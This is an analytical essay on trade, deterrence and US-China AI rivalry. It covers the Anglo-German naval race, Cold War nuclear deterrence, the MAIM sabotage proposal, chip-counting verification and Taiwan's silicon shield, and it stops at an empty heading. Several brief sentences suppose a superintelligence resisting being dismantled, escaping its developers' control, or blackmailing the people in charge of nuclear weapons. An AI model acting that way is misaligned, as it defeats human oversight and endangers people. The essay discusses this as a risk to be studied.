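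Britain's naval lead persuaded Germany to spend less on ships, but Germany moved the money to its army, and some of its naval leaders began to think that if war was coming, it should come soon. This is a discouraging precedent for those who want a decisive American lead in AI. If China gave up hope of catching up, it might likewise turn to other weapons or to a preventive attack.

The failure of the naval holiday bears on proposals to pause AI development. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so Britain and Germany could each have seen whether the other was keeping its word. The talks failed because Germany wanted British neutrality in return and Tirpitz wanted to keep building his fleet. AI projects are much harder to inspect than battleships, but better inspection would not have been enough to save the 1912 talks.

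The case provides no evidence about the danger of losing control of AI. A battleship built in a hurry might sink, but it could not escape its crew's control and threaten the country that built it, so the naval race could lead to catastrophe only through war.

In *What World War I can tell us about international commerce and war*, Gartzke and Lupu (2014) apply their reading to present-day powers, including the United States and China, but stress that it holds only if economics and war are related today as they were before 1914. There are several reasons to doubt that they are.

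Today's alliances look different from those of 1914. Germany allied itself with a partner that had few economic links to its likely enemies. America's main partners in East Asia, especially Taiwan, are among the most connected economies in the world, so they should be cautious according to Gartzke and Lupu's theory. North Korea, China's only treaty ally, more closely resembles Serbia or Austria-Hungary because it has almost no trade to lose.

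Governments also had much less time to negotiate in 1914. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its full army to the front, so once Russia mobilised, every day of talks made the German plan less likely to work. An ocean separates the United States from China, and neither is known to have a war plan that depends on attacking within days. Very fast military AI could bring back some of that time pressure.

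Nuclear weapons make a larger difference, as they do in the comparison with Japan in 1941. They should make the American and Chinese governments more careful than those of 1914, though Germany and Russia also thought the damage from a war would make the other side careful.

Finally, Britain and Germany traded different goods from those the United States and China trade today. British mills bought most of their synthetic dyes from Germany, so some chokepoints existed, but each country could build battleships in its own yards with its own steel and guns. Neither could have slowed the other's fleet much by refusing to sell it anything. The United States can slow Chinese AI by withholding chips, which gives it a way to affect the race and gives China a grievance, neither of which had a counterpart in the Anglo-German naval race.

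## How the nuclear arms race compares

Unlike Britain and Germany, which traded heavily and went to war, the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and stayed at peace with each other, even though they were enemies for more than forty years and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that each side feared nuclear retaliation. If that is right, such fear can keep great powers at peace even when they trade very little.

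### Trade across the Cold War divide

American trade with the Soviet Union was about $60 million in 1960, or roughly 0.01% of American national income. By 1979 it had grown to about $4.5 billion, still less than 0.2%. The comparable figure for Britain and Germany in 1913 was about 5%.

Both sides in the Cold War deliberately limited trade with each other. Soviet planners wanted an economy that could survive without capitalist suppliers. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology out of Soviet hands. CoCom was based in Paris, had no treaty behind it, and eventually had 17 members, most of them in NATO. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

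CoCom's export controls did little to slow the Soviet nuclear programme. With help from spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb before CoCom began work. It caught up with the United States in long-range missiles around 1970. The controls seem to have hurt Soviet computing more. In the 1970s Soviet factories were still building copies of IBM machines from the 1960s. A spy can steal the design of a bomb, and a determined state can make the material for it at home, but advanced computing needs a whole industry of suppliers. Today's chip controls are therefore more likely to succeed than CoCom's nuclear controls were.

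In 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements limiting their nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop. Nixon's government hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to show restraint, and promised to charge the same tariffs on Soviet goods as on those of most other countries. Congress then refused to allow those tariffs unless Moscow let its citizens emigrate freely, and it also limited export credit. Soviet leaders rejected the terms in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union was arming Cuban troops in Angola.

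This sequence fits Copeland's theory that states become less moderate when they lose hope of future trade. But one of the worst crises of the decade came in October 1973, when trade was growing fast. Moscow threatened to send troops to the Middle East, and Washington put its nuclear forces on alert.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter tried to put pressure on it by restricting trade. He cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain and allowed only the 8 million that an earlier agreement guaranteed. The Soviet Union bought more from Argentina, Canada, Australia and Europe, often at higher prices, and made up most of the shortfall. American farmers resented losing the business, and Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the Soviet Union was sensitive to the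 embargo but not very vulnerable, because it could buy grain from many other countries.

In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on scarce American technology. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months.

The United States and the Soviet Union traded too little for trade to restrain the Soviet Union much or give Washington much leverage. The Cold War is good evidence that great powers can avoid war without much trade, but we can't learn from it whether more trade would have made the peace safer.

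### Second-strike deterrence

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. A state without one has to worry in every crisis that its rival will destroy its weapons, so it may decide to fire them while it still can. This fear was reasonable in the 1950s, because most of the weapons were bombs for aircraft based at a limited number of airfields. From 1960 the United States also put missiles on submarines, which were very hard to find, and both the United States and the Soviet Union buried other missiles in concrete silos.

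Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union if it was able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. A few hundred large warheads could do that. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation must destroy almost all of the defender's weapons. If the defender has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Even if the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. These figures hold only if each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. An attack that disabled the system for giving launch orders could stop them all at once, so command systems need as much protection as the weapons.

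In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, Fearon describes how nuclear weapons changed great-power conflict. He compares a major war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could usually win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for anyone to try.

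Trade could affect such an auction much as it affects the bargaining model, because a government with more to lose might stop bidding earlier and its rival might bid higher.

A second-strike capability makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, so each side has some interest in the other having one. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, which left both open to retaliation. Leaked technology can have a similar effect by accident. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for shaping submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. Quieter attack submarines endangered the American fleet, but Moscow also had less reason to fear a surprise attack if its missile submarines were harder to find.

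### Near misses

The peace was more fragile than this logic suggests. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program running by mistake on American early-warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack. A faulty chip caused another false warning in June 1980. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

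Deterrence affects leaders' decisions, but it cannot prevent a computer fault. It can also make a fault more dangerous, because forces meant to retaliate must stay ready to fire. Even if the risk of nuclear war is only 0.5% a year, it adds up to a 50% chance within about 140 years. Rendall and colleagues warn that because nuclear war has not happened so far, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever.

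Trade could have helped with these incidents only indirectly. An officer has more reason to doubt a warning in a calm year than in a tense one. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. If trade makes serious disputes rarer, as the air-freight studies suggest, there are fewer moments when a false alarm might lead to war.

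### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can count | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Chips and data centres, but not what the AI can do |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Almost none for the weapons themselves | Very large |
| Can a lead be decisive? | Not once both sides can retaliate | Disputed |
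| Shared suppliers | Almost none | Several, above all in Taiwan |
| Harm from one's own system | Accidents and false alarms | Also loss of control |

Satellites could photograph a missile silo, and analysts knew roughly what the missile could do from watching its test flights, but a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

A technology is harder to limit when it has civilian value. Washington and Moscow scrapped most of their warheads after the 1980s without making their citizens poorer. A country that gave up most of its AI would lose much useful work, and the companies that sell AI would resist.

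The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it couldn't keep the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948. The American monopoly is weak evidence about AI, though, because AI already helps developers build its successors, which bombs don't do, so a small lead in AI might grow quickly.

The superpowers also had separate supplies of uranium. America got much of its early uranium from the Belgian Congo, and the Soviet Union got much of its supply from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The analyst Ben Thompson notes in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends physically on Taiwan, which is within easy reach of Chinese missiles.

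Nuclear weapons have sometimes behaved in ways their designers did not expect. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one of the ingredients would behave, and the fallout reached Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. But unlike a bomb, a superintelligence with the wrong goals might resist being dismantled. The threat of retaliation can make governments careful about attacking each other, but even perfect deterrence would not protect them if a race to build superintelligence produced a system that its own developers could not control.

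### Would nuclear deterrence survive advanced AI?

Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would probably survive advanced AI. A state with such AI could escape retaliation only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defence. A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so the attacker's leaders would struggle to get a reliable estimate of the odds, even from a very capable AI. The defender could also make the attack harder by using decoys and moving its weapons at random.

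AI might instead break into a rival's command system. Fearon answers that the rival could cut the system off more thoroughly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. A perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia, worried about American defences, has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean.

He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more tempting than it is now, and that the arms building needed to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers. If AI improved very quickly, a defender might not have time to build a new class of submarines, which takes many years. But an attacker would also need time to manufacture new sensors and weapons.

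Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it isn't evidence that such an attack would work. Fearon's argument looks strong for AI somewhat better than today's and weaker the further AI exceeds human ability.

If Fearon is right, neither Washington nor Beijing needs to reach superintelligence first to be safe from conquest, and one of the main reasons for racing disappears. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and other small groups make biological and chemical weapons. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against people without human direction.

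### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would feel so safe. In their view, a state would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. It might start by secretly spoiling a training run and later attack data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking sole control. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War.

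In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think sabotage is feasible because the data centres that train the best models are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and other states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to agree on which activities would provoke sabotage. Their main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. They also want states to allow inspections and to avoid hardening their projects in ways that a rival would see as an escalation, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences.

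MAIM differs greatly from second-strike deterrence, despite its name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike China and the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Economic ties matter here because they let one country interfere with another's project by cutting off supplies, without destroying anything. If China made all its own chips, an American government alarmed by a Chinese project could still use hackers or missiles, but it could not try a chip embargo first.

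### Visibility, thresholds and escalation

A government can't sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows the project exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can track chips and data centres but may miss an advance in methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 by releasing a strong model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. Progress might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Espionage creates another problem, because a rival can't easily tell whether an agent is checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

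Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence, and that spies would detect 90% of real bids but wrongly report one in 10% of the other years. They would then report a real bid in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two in three reports would be wrong. A government that attacked after every report would usually attack a harmless project.

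It's also unclear which AI advances should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal doesn't meet the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

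Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while outsiders would find it very hard to tell when people were no longer in charge of AI research. That research happens inside a company's computers, and AI already does a growing share of it.

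The third objection is that sabotage could start a war. Mazarr thinks neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He fears that each would watch the other so anxiously that they would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the prospect of sabotage will deter a state even if it could never identify the saboteur. But training runs also fail on their own, and a government that expects sabotage could blame its rival for an ordinary fault, with the same danger as the false alarms of the Cold War.

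Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since governments would spy on each other's projects and consider attacking them even if no one had named the practice. Agreed lines and inspections would make that situation safer. It's less clear that governments should announce that they're ready to attack before agreeing on either.

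The threat may also be too weak to deter. If sabotage costs a state only its AI project, the state loses no more by trying and failing than by giving up at the start. Suppose success would be worth 100, an attempt costs 5, and sabotage would stop nine attempts in ten. Trying is then worth

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

The state expects more from racing than the zero it gets by giving up, so it races. If it could expect benefits worth 20 from holding back, such as access to foreign chips and a share in the gains from AI, it would do better to stop. Trade could supply some of those benefits, but they would give the state a reason to stop only if it would lose them by racing.

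Several analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, would rather make AI projects hard to sabotage. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their data centres in case the promise fails. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to be able to ride out an attack, as its nuclear forces could in the Cold War. This approach is closer to second-strike logic than MAIM is, and would probably do more to prevent war. But protected data centres would also be safer places to build a dangerous system in secret, and MAIM is at least meant to prevent that.

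### Would anyone attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers when a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It examines how much leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. It concludes that such a war is unlikely.

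An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly may have better weapons and so expect an easier victory. According to the revised version, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to build AGI to keep its lead.

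Nuclear history supports the low estimate. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme while it alone had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear plants and asked whether Moscow would help, and in 1969 Soviet officials considered a similar attack. Neither government went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of a war that had already begun.

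Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, because a frightened rival might act on the exaggeration. He notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, since bold claims attract investors. He also suggests rewarding restraint, and thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A steady supply of chips or continued market access would be a reward of this kind.

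### Counting chips

Cold War treaties limited things that each side could count. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which both sides checked by satellite. It did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile, and their warheads multiplied while the number of launchers hardly changed. Later treaties also counted warheads and let inspectors visit bases. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

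AI may be harder to limit. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike and so widespread. Inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would give military AI systems distinct hardware or other markings. This might help limit AI weapons but would do little about a superintelligence that a civilian company built for ordinary customers.

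Brundage is more hopeful about counting computing power. Each chip can do a limited number of calculations a second, and few companies can make the best chips, so inspectors could work out how much computing power a country has and ask what it was used for. They would try to reduce "dark compute", the part that nobody has accounted for, until it was too small to matter.

TSMC and other foundries could report how many AI chips they had made, and inspectors could check these reports against the records of the firms that make the memory and package the chips. A register would list each chip's owner and location. Developers would declare their large training runs and keep records of them. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check whether the declared training would have produced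 that model.

Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a typical training run. If a treaty limited each run to 10²⁶ calculations, a developer would need about 29,000 of these chips to reach the limit in 100 days. That is too many to overlook if the chips are registered. Inspectors could also check a random sample instead of every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden project, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the misused chips.

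Random checks can't find chips that were never registered. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for more than 20 such runs at once. The limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If costs fell fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a run within the limit two years later could achieve what once took 16 times as much computing power. Negotiators would repeat the mistake of 1972 if they counted the hardware and ignored what people could get out of it.

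Brundage suggests making access to new chips depend on compliance, and perhaps building in a remote off switch for use if a country broke the rules. Beijing would be reluctant to accept that from an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Washington could also use a remote switch as a chokepoint in an unrelated dispute. China would at least want equal access to American data centres.

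Such a system works best while both countries buy from the same few suppliers. As China makes more of its own chips, TSMC's records will cover a smaller share of its computing power, and inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories. Washington would have less to offer too, because China wouldn't need permission to buy foreign chips if it had enough of its own. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so a register started soon could include most of the world's advanced chips.

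American export controls both help and hinder efforts to verify how much computing power China has. The ban on selling advanced chips encourages smuggling and domestic production, which add computing power that nobody outside China can count. Restrictions on chipmaking machines keep China's own output small, so there is less to find. If verification were the only goal, the best policy would be to sell China registered chips but withhold the machines to make its own. This is close to what Thompson recommends, but it would also narrow the American lead.

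## Taiwan: does shared need for its chips deter an attack or invite one?

Thompson favors selling China chips while withholding the machines to make them, mainly because he thinks China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it needs the island's chips. Other analysts think America's need for the same chips gives China a reason to attack.

China claims Taiwan, which has its own elected government, army and currency. China says it would rather unite with the island peacefully but has never ruled out force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

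### Two claims in one phrase

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is called the silicon shield. Craig Addison popularised the phrase in 2000. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) recounts his argument that Taiwan's dominance in computer hardware gave rich countries, above all the United States, strong reasons to prevent an attack. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, compares the chips to Kuwait's oil, which the United States went to war over in 1991. People later added that China would hurt itself by attacking, because its own factories need Taiwanese chips.

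China's need for the chips could restrain Beijing even if nobody would help Taiwan. America's need restrains Beijing only if Chinese leaders think it makes the United States more likely to fight. If they don't, America's need is a weakness they can exploit.

Taiwan supplies up to 60% of China's chip imports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?*, and in 2023 it sent China 54.2% of its chip exports. But since 2022 American rules have kept most of the best AI chips out of China. Both countries therefore rely on Taiwan for ordinary chips, while America relies on it far more for the best AI chips.

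### Whether a captured factory would work

Pham and Scholten think TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan, and that the usual account of the shield misses this. If TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a good reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and reach the technological frontier at once. But TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and its suppliers could cut these off after an invasion. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. Japan also makes roughly 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*.

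Pham and Scholten group Russia's targets in Ukraine, including gas and farmland, with the oil Japan wanted in 1941. A conqueror can use such resources without help from the countries it has angered.

Pham and Scholten tested the idea in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compares all international crises to see which ones escalated. An earlier version with the same title (2023) introduced the new variable, how far the goods that countries trade depend on inputs from abroad. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which involves describing each crisis by a set of conditions, such as heavy trade or reliance on foreign inputs, and looking for combinations that regularly go with escalation or its absence. For example, if crises between heavy traders in oil often escalate but crises between equally heavy traders in complex goods seldom do, the kind of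 goods may explain the difference. They conclude that complex supply chains on the whole promote peace and that moving production home can unintentionally endanger it.

The method suits the question because it can show that trade restrains states only in combination with other factors. But it doesn't estimate how much the risk falls, and its results can depend on where researchers set the threshold between high and low. The cases, like Copeland's, are crises, so they leave out any disputes that trade kept from becoming crises. Supply chains as complex as the one for chips are recent and mostly link rich countries that rarely fight each other. No army has captured a leading chip factory, so the study's chip case illustrates the theory without testing it.

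The claim about captured factories has more direct support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* points out that the plants also need equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and that without American support an occupier couldn't maintain the machines already there. McCallion's *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022) adds that fighting could damage the plants and that China would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers.

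McKinney is less confident. He expects that Chinese engineers would eventually get the factories working well enough. They have already surprised many people with an older generation of lithography machines, which SMIC used to make a type of chip that experts had thought required EUV light. But SMIC had Western equipment and parts, and each chip took more steps to make. Captured factories would probably produce little for years, so China could not count on them to win an AI race that it expected to end soon.

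Even if that is right, it shows only that China would gain nothing from the factories. How much China would lose depends on how many chips it was still buying from Taiwan before the war. If it used to buy 100 units a year and export controls have stopped 40, an invasion puts only the other 60 at risk. McKinney makes the same point and complains that supporters of export controls don't seem to understand it.

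### Thompson's proposal

In February 2025 Thompson argued in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that Washington had made China less dependent on Taiwan while America's AI industry had become more dependent on it. He proposed that Washington let Huawei and other Chinese firms have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips, while closing the loopholes that still let Chinese factories get Western chipmaking machines. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would then lose orders, and China would have less reason to develop its own advanced chips.

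Thompson also worries about timing. China has had good reason to wait, because the military balance around Taiwan shifts in its favour every year. But waiting would become the riskier choice if America were about to develop AI that gave it a decisive military advantage while China was cut off from Taiwan's chips. In that case, he wrote in 2026, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board". It could do this with missiles, without occupying the island, and would lose little by destroying factories whose chips it could no longer get.

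Copeland recommended much the same combination in 2022, advising that China be assured of access to Taiwanese chips but not to Dutch chipmaking machines. He was concerned with what Beijing expects to be able to buy, whereas Thompson is concerned with what it would lose in a war. The proposal addresses both concerns, provided China goes along with it.

China's conduct since then suggests that it might not. Thompson expected Huawei to choose better chips from TSMC if it could get them, despite what its founder had told Xi about not needing foreign suppliers. He may be right about Huawei, but when Washington approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government held the chips back from companies that wanted them. It would be even more suspicious of an offer that came with a tighter ban on machines, since the purpose would be obvious.

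Thompson accepts that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI". He and Amodei want opposite policies on chip sales largely because Amodei wants a large American lead, partly to allow time for safety work, while Thompson fears that such a lead would prompt China to attack Taiwan. A government could reasonably prefer Thompson's plan if it feared war more than a close race to superintelligence.

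### When America's need makes Taiwan a target

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) develops the same worry about China's motives. American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan, which is about 100 miles from China. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was close to an AI breakthrough and that they couldn't catch up, they might try to cut off the supply. An attack might then seem like a way both to achieve unification and to slow American AI.

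China would gain less from an attack as TSMC opened factories abroad, so its leaders might feel they had to act soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that several important dates fall close together. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready for an invasion by 2027, the year of the next Communist Party congress. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028, and some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI around then.

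They don't predict an attack. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing and point to China's weak economy and to corruption and inexperience in its armed forces. They also doubt that Chinese leaders think AGI is imminent. China seems more interested in using AI in robots and other applications.

An attack would also be a slow way for China to catch up, because America would lose its supply of new chips but could keep using the ones it has. According to Epoch AI, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Even if American computing power stopped growing and China's grew by half each year, China would need almost five years to draw level. If superintelligence were two years away, an attack would probably come too late, and if it were fifteen years away, America would have time to build replacement factories. The strategy makes most sense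 for timelines in between, and only if China could keep its own supply growing during a war.

But leaders who expected to lose the race might settle for slowing America down. They might also misjudge how long they had. The danger that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe depends on what Chinese leaders believe, so Mueller's warning against exaggerating the military power of AGI applies here too.

### Politics and blockades

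Many analysts think both sides of this debate exaggerate the importance of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wanted Taiwan before chips existed and would want it just as much if the island were poor and agricultural. McCallion calls the chip industry a weak incentive to invade, because China couldn't run it, and a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous losses if it thought it would otherwise lose Taiwan for good.

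McKinney replies that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and hasn't invaded, so its leaders must be weighing costs. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks chips can't matter at all, but it doesn't show that they matter much. He also cites a popular Chinese columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a "springboard" for the mainland economy, but a columnist's view doesn't show how China's leaders would decide. Chips could tip a close decision, but would probably make no difference if Taiwan declared independence.

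China could also blockade the island instead of invading. Its ships could turn back some cargoes and let others through without damaging any factories. A full blockade would still shut down the chip plants, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. But China could tighten or loosen the blockade in stages and stop if the response was too strong.

Pham and Scholten answer that their argument also covers blockades, though less strongly. Any disruption in Taiwan would hurt chip firms elsewhere, so their governments would have reason to punish China. They could deter it by stating in advance what would trigger punishment and what would end it. But the threat to cut off TSMC's foreign supplies works better against an invasion than a blockade. If the factories were still in Taiwanese hands and supplying Nvidia, America would hurt itself by closing them. It would have to cut off China's own chipmakers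 instead, and export controls already restrict their supplies, so America has less left to threaten.

### Threatening to destroy the factories

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. McKinney and Harris would therefore rely less on stopping an invasion and more on making China regret it, without threatening a war between great powers.

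To make the threat believable, they suggest American plans to evacuate the engineers and a mechanism that would automatically destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. Sweden made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Germany in the Second World War. They also propose prearranged sanctions, Taiwanese plans to hit SMIC's factory in Shanghai with missiles, and hints from Washington that Japan, South Korea and Australia might acquire nuclear weapons. Such hints might deter an invasion, but nuclear weapons in those countries would create more ways for a future war in Asia to become a catastrophe.

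Besides punishment, McKinney and Harris's plan calls for Washington to state plainly that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence, so that China doesn't think it will lose the island by waiting. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't take Taiwan if it were offered, because "it's not wantable". McKinney and Harris hope to make Chinese leaders see Taiwan that way again.

The Council on Foreign Relations objects that the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants is unnecessary, since America could disable them by withholding equipment, and that it helps Chinese propaganda. In 2023 China's foreign minister accused Washington of secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Taiwanese people may be less willing to resist if they believe this. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan needs advanced chips to build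 its own missiles, and recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead. The threat is also hard to believe, because the Taiwanese would gain nothing by wrecking their own economy once an invasion had succeeded. The plan therefore needs an automatic trigger.

McKinney answers that the Chinese propaganda usually left out the condition that China would have to invade first. He thinks a loss that is certain deters better than one that engineers might undo. He is encouraged by a Bloomberg report of May 2024 that ASML can switch off its EUV machines remotely. The Dutch government has practised this, and a foreign company has less to lose than Taiwan from switching off the machines. But China could cut the 15 undersea cables that connect the island to the internet, and McKinney doubts that Taiwan's satellite links could replace them.

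The threat to destroy the factories is meant to deter a government that wants to use them. It would not deter the attack that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear, in which China wants to stop America from getting chips, because destroying the factories would also stop America from getting them. A remote shutdown has some of the same weakness, but ASML could turn the machines back on if China withdrew.

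### What a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, a figure that covers much more than chips. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, put the first-year cost of destroying TSMC alone at $2 trillion. Chips may therefore account for roughly a fifth of the damage, though the two estimates may not be strictly comparable. Copeland notes that sanctions would also hurt China badly.

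On these numbers, fighting only for the chips would make no sense for the United States. The country would risk losing $10.6 trillion to save $2 trillion, and it probably wouldn't save the $2 trillion, since chip factories are unlikely to survive a war around them. McCallion reaches the same conclusion. He also warns that an American military build-up could persuade Beijing that it must act before its chances get worse.

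This weakens Addison's version of the silicon shield but doesn't refute it. The chips add to the United States' other reasons for defending Taiwan, including its alliances and the island's democracy. The prospect of American intervention may deter China even if it is far from certain. But Taiwan would be unwise to treat the chips as a guarantee. McCallion thinks Taiwan's faith in the shield has probably contributed to its low defence spending.

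### Four cases

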